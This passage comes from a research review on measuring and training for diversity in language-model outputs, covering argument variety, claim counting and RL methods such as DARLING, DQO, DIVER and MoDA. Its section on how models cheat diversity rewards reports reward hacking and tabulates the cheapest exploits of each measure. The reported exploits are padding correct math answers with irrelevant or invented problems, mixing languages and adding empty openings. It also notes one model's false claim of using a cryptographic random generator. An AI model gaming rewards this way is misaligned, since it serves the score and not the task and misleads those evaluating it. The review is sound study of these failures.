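Asking for variety brought the share of supporting essays into line with the human share but barely changed how firmly the models took sides. Balance measures how many essays take each side and strength measures how firmly each essay takes it, so neither depends on the reasons given. For example, the earlier set of four clean-air and four lost-trade answers is perfectly balanced but has a unique rate of 0.

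Essays on opposite sides can share reasons. In 26 debates, 12.7% of the models' sub-arguments also appeared in an essay on the opposite side, compared with 6.5% for people. The stance results are less certain than the argument results because only one researcher checked the stance labels on 20 essays and agreed with 70% of them.

### Were the human writers chosen to disagree?

The human writers were not a random sample. The Times feature that ran the debates, Room for Debate (2017), invited "knowledgeable outside contributors" and let readers suggest experts. Its description does not mention choosing people who disagree, but editors have a reason to avoid inviting two people who will make the same point. In National Review's *N.Y. Times Room for Debate*, one contributor counted three of the seven writers in a debate about Israel and the Palestinians as for Israel and four as against. An editor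 seeking balance would aim for such a split, though this is only one debate.

The magazine forums consist of a lead essay and commissioned replies. Boston Review quotes praise for responses that "illuminate all facets of an argument". Someone who replies to an essay has little reason to repeat it, whereas each model saw only the question. The human unique rates therefore reflect the variety a skilled editor can assemble, and eight people stopped in the street might repeat each other much more.

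Coverage can also be compared with how often people repeat each other. Since 62% of human main arguments were unique within their debate, the rest of a panel would have covered a given writer's argument only 38% of the time. A single model that wrote as many essays as the panel covered at least 50% of the panel's arguments. The comparison is rough, because coverage counts an argument once however many people made it, and because a panel chosen to avoid repetition is weak evidence of how much a second, separately invited panel would repeat it. But it gives no support to the idea that 50% coverage is poor by human standards. There is much stronger evidence that models give the same typical answer to a plain question.

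An argument also isn't worse just because no one on a small panel made it. In a debate about salt shakers on restaurant tables, three models argued for removing them to improve public health. None of the six human writers did, although it is an obvious and respectable argument. To estimate the chance that the next animal they find will belong to a new species, ecologists use the share of animals found so far that are the only one of their species. Because 62% of arguments appeared only once, the same reasoning suggests that another invited writer would probably have added a new one. *Argument Collapse* measures variety, not quality, so it doesn't show how many of the models' extra arguments were worth making.

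### Automatic evaluators favour common arguments

Developers often decide which outputs are good with language models or with reward models, which predict human preferences. The researchers ran six such evaluators on 102 debates that contained both common and unique arguments. An argument was common if it appeared in at least two essays by people or at least two by models. The researchers also compared human and model essays that made the same main argument. The table gives the share of debates in which each evaluator favoured the essays named at the top.

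| Evaluator | Common over unique, human essays | Common over unique, model essays | Model over human, same argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% | 100% |
| LLM judge, MT-Bench method | 64.3% | 69.4% | 89.3% |
| LLM judge, WildBench method | 70.3% | 64.0% | 89.5% |
| LLM judge of argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% | 96.2% |
| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

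Only the first and last figures for the creative-writing model could easily be due to chance. Training a model to score well with one of the other evaluators would probably push it towards common arguments. The same problem could affect a quality gate, which gives credit for diversity only to outputs that score well enough.

It is harder to say whether the evaluators are wrong to favour common arguments. Several people may make the same argument because it is the best one available, and even the judge of argument quality, which rates 15 separate qualities, favoured them. The researchers did not ask human readers to rate the essays. The preference for model essays is more worrying, because both essays in those pairs made the same main argument.

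### Counting factual claims

When models answer questions of fact, the relevant unit may be a single claim instead of a reason for a position. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of claims that 27 models make about 155 topics, from the Berlin Wall to renewable energy. They asked about each topic with 200 different prompts and used a language model to split the answers into about 70 million claims.

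They treat two claims as the same if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must also accept the other. "Cars pollute the city centre" and "The city centre is polluted by cars" therefore count as the same claim. "Diesel cars pollute the city centre" entails that cars do, but not the other way round, so it counts as a separate claim. Checking every pair would take too long, so for each new claim a program uses embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims and tests entailment only for those. The new claim joins the cluster of its best match or starts a new one.

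Embeddings alone would not have been enough, because they can rate contradictory claims as similar. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" had a similarity of 0.94. An LLM judge also found clusters built only from embeddings less coherent, scoring them 3.48 out of 5 compared with 4.17 for entailment. But entailment can separate claims that belong together. The judge found that 13.8% of the leftover claims it checked belonged in an existing cluster, and each of these is wrongly counted as a separate kind.

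Wright and colleagues turn the clusters into an effective number with the order-1 Hill formula. Before comparing models, they estimate how much of each model's range of claims the sample has captured:

V = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of clusters with one claim and f₂ the number with two. If a sample of 100 claims has 20 clusters with one claim and 10 with two, V is 0.80, so the next claim has about a 20% chance of being new. The samples are then shrunk until all the models have the same V. With samples of equal size, a model with many rare claims would look less diverse than it is, because more of its claims would be missing from the sample.

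GPT-5 had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, more than five times that of GPT-4o. Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. When the team scored the same answers by average embedding similarity, most of this increase disappeared. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an effective number of 3,110 claims, higher than any model. Giving models passages from search results made their answers more varied. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

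The result for size is hard to interpret because the team did not check whether the claims were true. A model that invents a different birthplace for Shannon each time is counted as making several kinds of claim, and smaller models may make more such mistakes. The scores also measure the variety many people would see if they asked about a topic in many ways, so they are weak evidence of how much ten answers to one prompt would differ.

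Claims are usually much narrower than reasons. "Exhaust fumes aggravate asthma" and "Exhaust fumes harm people's lungs" are distinct claims because the second does not entail the first, but a reader would probably call them one reason to close the city centre. A topic can therefore have thousands of distinct claims but only a handful of reasons.

### Choosing how specific a reason should be

The level of detail can change a score as much as the texts do. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. A language model summarized each essay as a list of points, and a program grouped the points by their shared words. With a strict cut-off, 98% of the points in essays written alone were distinct, compared with 95% in essays written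 with InstructGPT. With a loose cut-off, the figures were 54% and 49%. Essays written with InstructGPT had the lowest share of distinct points at every cut-off, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

Another approach is to fix the list of reasons in advance. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) introduced key point analysis, which matches each argument to a short list of general statements. These should be broad enough to match many arguments but specific enough to be informative. The team first tried headlines from a debating website, but some were much more specific than others. They then asked a professional debater to write up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics, without seeing the arguments crowdworkers had written.

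Eight annotators matched each of about 6,600 arguments to the key points, and a match counted only if at least 60% of the annotators chose it. The debater's list covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 4.7% matched no key point, and the annotators could not agree on the remaining 22.8%. They disagreed, for example, about the argument that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push those views on their children. Some matched it to the point that parents are not qualified to teach, and others to the point that no one can regulate homeschools.

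A fixed list of key points makes an effective number easy to calculate. Four key points supporting a ban on homeschooling had 61, 20, 15 and 9 matching arguments, which gives an order-2 Hill number of 2.5. Six key points opposing a ban had 28, 25, 21, 21, 13 and 7, which gives 5.3. The crowd's reasons for opposing a ban were about twice as diverse as its reasons for supporting one. But a new argument that isn't on the list adds nothing to the score, so researchers should also report the share of arguments that match no key point.

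Language models can do some of this checking. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) asked one to count how many reference key points a generated list covers and how many of its entries are distinct. A list of eight entries with six distinct ones has a redundancy of 0.25. Reporting both coverage and redundancy matters because a long, repetitive list can still cover many key points. At its best setting, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy, though on only three topics.

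Researchers can also keep several levels of detail. *From Key Points to Key Point Hierarchy* (Cattan, Eden and colleagues, 2023) arranges key points in a tree, with specific points below the general ones they support. In hotel reviews, for example, praise for quick check-in goes below praise for the staff. A tree for the eight answers about the city centre could combine the coarse, medium and fine counts from earlier, with two arguments at the top level, where public health covers both clean air and safety, three at the next and four at the lowest. If one model gives more varied reasons than another at all three levels, the comparison does not depend on which level researchers choose.

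Building the tree still takes judgement. When a second team of annotators rebuilt seven of the study's twelve trees, the relations they drew between key points matched the originals with an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Those trees organize customer reviews, but reasons in a political debate may be harder to sort because one reason can support several more general ones.

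## How do training methods reward diversity, and how do models cheat them?

Most researchers apply diversity scores to texts that a model has already written. A few teams instead use such a score as a training reward, so that the model's later answers become more diverse. Training makes a model more likely to produce anything that raises the reward, including text that nobody wants, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A reward therefore has to be harder to game than a score used only for comparison.

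Most of the methods below build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, typically four to eight, and a program or a reward model scores each one. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. If all eight answers about closing the city centre get the same score, training doesn't favour any of them. Adding a diversity reward gives them different scores.

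### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

In a method called DARLING, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning:

reward = quality × (other answers that differ / all other answers)

Each of the four clean-air answers differs from four of the other seven, and each answer about safety or lost trade differs from six. If every answer has a quality of 0.7, the clean-air answers get a reward of 0.4 and the rest get 0.6. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the clean-air argument less probable and the safety and lost-trade arguments more probable. An answer with a quality of 0 gets no reward, however unusual it is.

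Li and colleagues trained a small language model to classify whether two answers differ, using human labels from NoveltyBench. Its labels matched human labels on 78 of 100 test pairs. For mathematics, they trained a second classifier to recognize different solution strategies, using labels from a larger language model.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for answer length.

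| Further training | Different answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality × new four-word phrases | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of this model's variety, while DARLING preserved it. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, DARLING raised the count from 2.95 to 4.26, while quality-only training lowered it to 2.31.

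The third row of the table comes from a simpler reward, the share of an answer's four-word phrases that appear in no other answer. It nearly matched DARLING on win rate and scored slightly higher on a set of creative-writing prompts, but it led to far fewer answers that differed in meaning.

DARLING's gain in variety also depends on a change to GRPO, which normally divides each answer's distance from the average reward by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues removed this step, which can make tiny differences in quality matter as much as large ones. When they kept it, DARLING's count was only 3.35. Removing it from quality-only training raised the count by just 0.2, so most of the gain came from combining the classifier with this change.

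The counts also come from a classifier trained on the same labels as the one used in the reward. If the two share mistakes, training could raise the count through differences that people would not care about. Some published examples suggest how this might happen. In one, a user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and said no reasoning was needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and gave reasons each time. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

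When the same model had to pick a number, it chose 53 twice in four answers. Three of the four answers claimed that the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, although the model was only writing text. Adding a new explanation to a repeated answer may be an easy way to make it look different. The quality score might also have encouraged longer explanations, and the study did not test which of the two was responsible.

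### Choosing varied examples to learn from

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to preference tuning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model separates the good ones from the poor ones. Training then uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred example and the most typical poor answer as the rejected one.

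Suppose there are four good answers about the city centre, three about clean air and one about lost trade, and three poor ones, two about clean air and one about safety. The training pair would be the good answer about lost trade and a poor one about clean air. The method uses diversity to choose an answer from each group, but the preferred answer always comes from the good group, so a poor answer can't be preferred just because it is unusual.

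DivPO, a training method from Lanchantin and colleagues, judges how unusual an answer is by, for example, its probability under the model or its word counts. An improbable answer may just be oddly worded, so the method can favour new phrasing over new ideas. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DivPO, the model gave 4.34 different answers out of 10, about twice as many as with quality-only training, but its win rate was 5 points lower, at 43.5%.

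### Rewarding distance between embeddings

DQO (diversity quality optimization) needs no labels for equivalent answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, calculate its diversity reward from the answers' embeddings. Leaving out a penalty for moving too far from the original model, DQO maximizes:

total quality + α · ln det(L)

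L is the table of similarities between the answers, and α sets the weight of diversity. The determinant, det(L), is the squared volume of the shape that the answers' embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single duplicate would outweigh every other part of the reward. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal. For two answers, the determinant then becomes 4 − s², and its logarithm ranges only from 1.10 for identical answers to 1.39 for unrelated ones. An answer's diversity reward is how much the score would drop without it. In a group of four, each answer's reward is 0.22 if all four are identical and 0.69 if all are unrelated.

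The size of the added number matters a great deal. With 0.1 instead of 1, the gap between identical and unrelated answers grows from 0.47 to 2.12, so diversity has more than four times as much influence. In a test on everyday instructions, this change raised distinct-4, the share of different four-word phrases, from 0.69 to 0.96. But quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44 on the reward model's scale. (Another of the study's tables gives the starting quality as 5.92, which would still be a large drop.)

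Chen and colleagues compared the determinant with mean pairwise distance by training models to recommend a city to visit and collecting 100 recommendations from each model. The effective number in this table is the order-2 Hill number.

| Reward | Cities | Most common cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.06 |
| Quality and mean distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 2.64 |
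| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 3.42 |

Rewarding mean distance led the model to concentrate on two cities, as expected, because this measure tends to favor separate clusters. Rewarding the determinant worked better, but the count of 11 cities exaggerates its advantage because the model recommended seven of them only once.

In wider tests, DQO generally increased variety of wording with little loss of quality. To check whether the answers also varied in meaning, Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the diversity of answers to 18 prompts. The average score was 0.66, where 1 means a full preference for DQO and 0.5 means no preference. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge and describe its scores as highly correlated with the human ones, but the 18 published pairs of scores have a correlation of only about 0.41. The human judgements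 are therefore the better evidence that DQO helps, though there are few of them.

A competing method in the same tests gives extra reward to good answers that the model was unlikely to write. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it raised distinct-4 from 0.32 to 0.86, but the share of problems with at least one correct solution in ten attempts fell from 87.9% to 80.4%. DQO raised distinct-4 only to 0.42 but increased the share of solved problems to 91.2%. More varied wording therefore did not reliably indicate more useful attempts.

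### Adding irrelevant text to a correct answer

One kind of cheating is especially easy in mathematics because a program usually checks only the final answer. The model can write anything around that answer without losing the reward for being correct.

When Chen and colleagues used DQO with such a check to train a model on GSM8K, the model solved the problem and then added unrelated material. In one example, it correctly worked out that someone had 110 coins, then started a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The determinant does not prevent this, because it rewards embeddings that point in different directions, and ending each answer with a different irrelevant passage produces such embeddings.

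Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would not be rewarded. The model got around this by adding text on a related subject. For example, after working out how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it invented and solved another problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The response stayed close to the prompt in embedding space, but the extra problem didn't help answer the original question.

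Li and colleagues saw a similar result when they rewarded a model for using new four-word phrases on math problems. The model switched to another language or wrote about how difficult the problem was. In one example, it gave the answer 8 and then added sections on the hard parts, what it had learned and how difficult it rated the problem.

For example, a 100-word solution has 97 four-word phrases. If 60 of them also appear in other solutions, the share of new phrases is 37/97, or 38%. Adding 100 words of unique reflections raises the share to 137/197, or 70%, which nearly doubles the reward without changing the solution.

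The phrase reward did not improve the model's first-attempt accuracy. Across four competition benchmarks, it averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% for DARLING. With 128 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved was 54.5% with the phrase reward, 53.4% with correctness alone and 61.0% with DARLING.

Chen and colleagues stopped the cheating by using a reward model to score the whole response instead of checking only the answer, so irrelevant endings lower the quality score. This fix gives up the main advantage of training on mathematics, which is that answers can be checked exactly without a model's judgment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it limits where DQO can be used.

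### Rewarding diversity only in correct answers

DIVER keeps the exact check but restricts who gets the diversity reward. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to score how much a solution differs from the rest of its group:

- Textual diversity is 1 minus the solution's average BLEU score, which measures shared phrases, against each other solution.
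- Equational diversity is the share of its equations that appear in none of the others.

Only correct solutions earn a diversity bonus, and DIVER limits its size:

reward = 1 + λ · min(diversity, 0.65) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

The weight λ starts at 0.1 and falls during training, so that the model explores early and concentrates on accuracy later. At the start, a correct solution with a diversity of 0.4 gets a reward of 1.04. Because of the cap, diversity above 0.65 adds no reward, so a correct solution with a diversity of 0.9 gets 1.065, the same as one with 0.65.

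Hu and colleagues also tested letting wrong answers earn the bonus. Responses became extremely long, and accuracy on test problems fell sharply. A length penalty kept the responses shorter, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding only correct solutions avoided both problems.

The small bonus can do so much damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the step that Li and colleagues removed. If all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only in the diversity bonus. The division enlarges these differences until they matter as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the model learns to give more varied wrong answers. With DIVER's restriction, all eight attempts get 0 and training doesn't favour any of them.

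Hu and colleagues also try to prove that the bonus can't change which behaviour is best, but their proof does not properly account for the end of a response. By their own calculation, a reward for the diversity of the finished text remains, and it can change which response scores highest. The cap and the restriction to correct answers are therefore the real safeguards.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.7% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks with a GRPO baseline, 42.3% with DIVER using textual diversity, 43.0% with DIVER using equational diversity, and 43.1% with DIVER using both. These accuracy gains don't show whether the solutions used different methods.

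The GRPO baseline produced more diverse solutions than DIVER even by DIVER's own measures, scoring 0.81 against 0.70 for textual diversity and 0.58 against 0.48 for equational diversity. The baseline's extra variety may have come partly from aimless attempts, since it solved fewer problems. DIVER's textual score was also above the cap of 0.65, so training gave little incentive to raise it further.

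The equation score has a weakness that the tests did not examine. A program finds equations by their formatting and compares them as written, so "x + 2 = 5" and "2 + x = 5" count as different. A solution whose four equations all appear in other solutions scores 0. Adding four trivial equations that none of them contain would raise its score to 0.5, and the answer would still be correct.

### Quality gates and penalties

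Open-ended requests have no correct answer that a program could check, so a quality gate uses a minimum quality score instead. Answers that score below the minimum get no credit for being different. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines such a gate with several penalties in a method called MoDA.

MoDA trains one model to play six roles. The prompt identifies each role only by number ("You are role 1"), so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. All six roles answer the same request, and each answer's diversity reward is the distance from its embedding to the nearest embedding among the other five answers. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits factual questions.

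To set the gate, the untrained model answers each request five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is:

lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. The threshold adapts to the difficulty of the request, but it can be low. In this example, an answer can score clearly below the original model's average of 5 and still earn full credit for diversity.

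Better answers also get a quality reward, but it levels off above the threshold. Diversity has a weight of 100 and quality a weight of 1, so once an answer passes the gate, making it more different may raise the total reward much more than making it better. Maintaining quality therefore depends mostly on the gate.

Three penalties cover tricks the gate may miss. They apply to answers longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), answers in the wrong language, and answers with formatting problems, such as mentioning the role number. The formatting penalty appears in the main formula but not in the detailed description of the algorithm.

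The next table compares versions of MoDA that are all based on Qwen3-8B and had the same amount of training. Distance is the mean embedding distance between answers to open-ended requests. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, run with role numbers in the prompt.

| Training reward | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
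| Quality + diversity | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Quality + 10 × diversity | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Gated diversity, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Gated diversity, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

Without a gate, raising the diversity weight from 1 to 10 made the model almost useless on these tests, while its diversity score approached the maximum. The gate made a much higher weight safe. Training with a single role gave nearly the same result, so the separate roles contributed little in this comparison.

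With twice as much training, the distance reached 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model. When the model had to name a shade of blue 100 times, it named 40 different ones, about 22 more than before. But when it had to propose research papers, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and quality fell slightly.

The results are harder to trust for the version that reasons before answering. The distance between its answers to the open-ended requests was 0.909, or a similarity of 0.09. That is lower than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found between answers to unrelated requests, although they used a different embedding model. On NoveltyBench, the reasoning version's distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of its answers may therefore have been less relevant to what the user asked.

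*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that MoDA beats all its competitors on diversity and quality together. For the open-ended requests, however, "quality" means accuracy on the seven general tests without role numbers rather than the quality of the varied answers, so the comparison could miss this kind of drift.

The gate also failed to stop two observed cheats, because it can only exclude answers that its reward model scores poorly. When training another model, GLM-4-9B, MoDA had to increase the language penalty greatly because the model mixed languages so often. The model also added empty openings such as "As a model...", because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the 4.14 it had before training.

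The MoDA team also retrained the competing methods on Qwen3-8B. On the general tests, accuracy was 57.9% for DARLING, 62.9% for the original model and 66.2% for DivPO. On the research proposals, DARLING's distance rose from 0.155 to 0.541 while quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Li and colleagues had found higher quality with DARLING than with DivPO, but they used a different model and measured win rates. Each team was comparing its own method with others, so the ranking of DARLING and DivPO remains uncertain.

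Image generators can also become repetitive when developers train them for quality. GARDO, a method from 2025, increases the reward for images that are both good and unlike the others in their group. As with DARLING, an unusual but poor image should get no extra reward.

### The cheapest way to raise each measure

The table below lists the easiest known or likely way to raise each kind of measure when it serves as a reward. "Observed" means researchers saw the behaviour in a trained model. "Formula only" means the behaviour follows from how the score is calculated, but none of these training studies demonstrated it.

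| Measure | Cheapest way to raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new four-word phrases | Switch language or add comments after the solution | Observed |
| New wording and equations, rewarded even in wrong answers | Write much longer responses | Observed |
| Share of new equations, rewarded only in correct answers | Rewrite equations or add trivial ones | Formula only |
| Mean pairwise distance | Alternate between a few answers that are far apart | Observed |
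| Determinant of embedding similarities | Add unrelated text after the answer | Observed |
| Determinant multiplied by similarity to the prompt | Add unnecessary text on a related subject | Observed |
| Distance to the nearest other answer | Mix languages | Observed |
| Vendi Score with embeddings | Add a different irrelevant passage to each answer | Formula only |
| Low probability under the model, as in DivPO | Use odd wording for a familiar idea | Formula only |
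| Classifier that detects equivalent answers | Repeat an answer with a new explanation | Formula only, though some DARLING outputs fit |
| Balance of stances | Argue each side equally often, always with the same reason | Formula only |
| Unique rate of arguments | Make obscure claims that no other answer makes | Formula only |
| Coverage of a list of viewpoints | Mention every viewpoint in every answer | Formula only |

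## Does rewarding diversity produce different ways of solving a problem?

DIVER gives a model a bonus for new equations, which the model can produce by finding another method or by writing out the same one differently. To find out which happens, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, counted the methods that models used before and after training with DIVER or with DQO, which rewards differences between embeddings. They call variation in the methods behind correct solutions approach-level diversity.

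### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the problem is set up, such as defining a new function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as placing a figure on coordinates or reasoning from its shape alone

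In one of the problems, a triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the task is to find the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C. Six solutions by one model all start by calculating that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines, and all six arrive at 4√10. If each theorem counts as a different tool, the six solutions contain three approaches.

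To check whether people can apply the definition, the researchers collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems, chosen so that about half the pairs shared an approach. Seventeen annotators labelled the pairs, two per pair, and the two agreed on 80% of pairs (Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6). Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in both geometry and counting and probability. The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves.

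They then had GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into approaches, with instructions to merge solutions when a difference was unclear. It matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs, including 62 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed. It is therefore reliable on clear cases, but its decisions on borderline ones could easily have been different.

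Many problems have only one practical approach, so the researchers kept only problems for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. About a third of the competition problems in MATH, a standard training collection, passed this filter, compared with only 9 of 1,319 school problems in GSM8K.

### Why common measures miss the method

Much of a solution's text has little to do with its method. Most solutions restate the problem, take the same first steps and format the answer the same way. On the median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. On problems where solutions shared many words, word-pair overlap and embedding distance were much worse at telling approaches apart.

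Paraphrase causes the opposite error. The researchers reworded solutions without changing the method, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes moved solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. Changing the layout as well made little difference.

Lee and colleagues then tested five diversity measures on sets of four solutions to the same problem. The measures were word-pair overlap, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence. Each comparison used two sets, one of which contained one more approach than the other according to the GPT-5.2 judge, and the measure should have rated that set as more diverse. All five did well at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much less accurate when comparing two approaches with three or three with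 four.

Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs with different approaches changes much more in the easiest comparison:

| Comparison | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 against 4 |
| Two against three | 4 against 5 |
| Three against four | 5 against 6 |

Suppose solutions are 0.2 apart if they share an approach and 0.4 apart if they don't. The mean distance rises from 0.20 to 0.33 in the first comparison but only from 0.33 to 0.37 in the second, so random variation in wording can more easily hide the second increase. When the researchers compared single pairs instead of sets, the measures did about as well as in the easiest set comparison, though results varied a lot between problems. The distances partly reflect differences in method, but not enough to detect one extra approach in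 a set that already has two or three.

### Comparing solutions step by step

Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) is meant to get around the problem of wording. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model summarize each solution in three to five steps, leaving out the specific numbers, and then embed each step. For every step of the shorter summary, they find the closest step in the longer one and average the distances:

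RPD(A, B) = (1/m) · Σ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

Here aᵢ are the m steps of the shorter summary and bⱼ are the steps of the longer one. If the three steps of one solution lie 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 from their closest matches, RPD is 0.25. A more detailed retelling of the same method correctly scores close to 0. But RPD also counts shared setup, so the opening step that all six triangle solutions share would lower every score between them. RPD is also near 0 if the longer solution contains every step of the shorter one and adds a new idea.

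Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems with at least ten solutions each. For each problem, they used each measure to pick the two solutions it rated most different, and an LLM judge decided whether the two used different strategies. The judge found different strategies in 53% of the pairs picked using RPD, compared with 48% for embeddings of the summaries, 40% for embeddings of the full solutions and 27% for random choice.

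These percentages are hard to trust. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels on 100 pairs, it was right about 78% of the time, but it called 13 of the 50 same-strategy pairs different. That 26% error rate is almost the same as the success rate of random choice. In a separate check, the same language model found only one strategy among all the solutions for 58% of the problems in the collection. If that is right, no measure could have found a truly different pair for much more than 42% of problems, so some of RPD's successes were probably the judge's mistakes. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, although RPD's lead of five problems in 100 over summary embeddings could be due to chance.

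Lee and colleagues found that RPD was no better than word-pair overlap at telling approaches apart. This is consistent with the earlier result from Ju and colleagues, who compared RPD with embeddings but not with word overlap. In both studies, RPD beat embeddings of full solutions. RPD is still in use, and *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) uses it to measure how far strategies diverge.

Ju and colleagues used RPD to choose training examples, not as a reward. They trained one model on 100 problems with three dissimilar solutions each, and another on 300 problems with one solution each. Given 16 attempts per problem, the first model solved 2.8 percentage points more problems on average across three benchmarks. But its solutions were hardly more varied than the second model's. Their average RPD was slightly higher on problems of medium difficulty (15.8 compared with 15.2) and lower on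 easier problems (12.6 compared with 13.3). Its higher score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned more methods.

### Fewer approaches after training

To measure the effect of diversity rewards, Lee and colleagues estimated how many different approaches 16 correct solutions to a problem would contain on average. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, had GPT-5.2 group the correct ones by approach, and used rarefaction to calculate the average for a random 16 of them. A rare approach adds less than 1 to this score. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and 4 use another, the score is 1.69.

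The experiments used two Qwen2.5 base models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps on MATH. The scores cover 150 problems that every version of the smaller model solved at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so they provide little evidence about problems the models can barely solve.

| Training | 3B | 3B, average of three runs | 3B, Claude as judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
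| None | 2.302 | – | 2.129 | 1.956 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.786 | 1.707 | 1.791 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 | 1.766 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 1.519 | 1.613 | 1.756 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equational diversity | 1.884 | 1.753 | 1.712 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its starting version, whether the judge was GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking of the training methods is much less certain. Over three runs of the 3B model, the standard deviations were 0.09 to 0.14, as large as most of the differences between methods. DIVER with equational diversity ranked above GRPO when GPT-5.2 was the judge and below it when Claude was.

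For the 3B model, the diversity rewards gave no reliable benefit over ordinary training, but there is no good evidence that they did harm. With the 7B model, all three diversity methods scored 0.19 to 0.25 below GRPO, but each score comes from a single run. Longer training did not help either. After 200 steps, the 3B model scored 1.450 with GRPO, 1.587 with DQO and 1.453 with textual DIVER.

Ordinary reinforcement learning may narrow the range of methods a model uses, because making one solution more probable also changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect for correct solutions to competition problems. Reinforcing one solution tended to make others with the same method more probable, while solutions with different methods gained little or became less probable. A method that already produces most of the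 correct solutions therefore gets most of the reinforcement. Huang and colleagues argue that, under typical training settings, this pushes a model towards a single method for each problem.

### More varied versions of the same method

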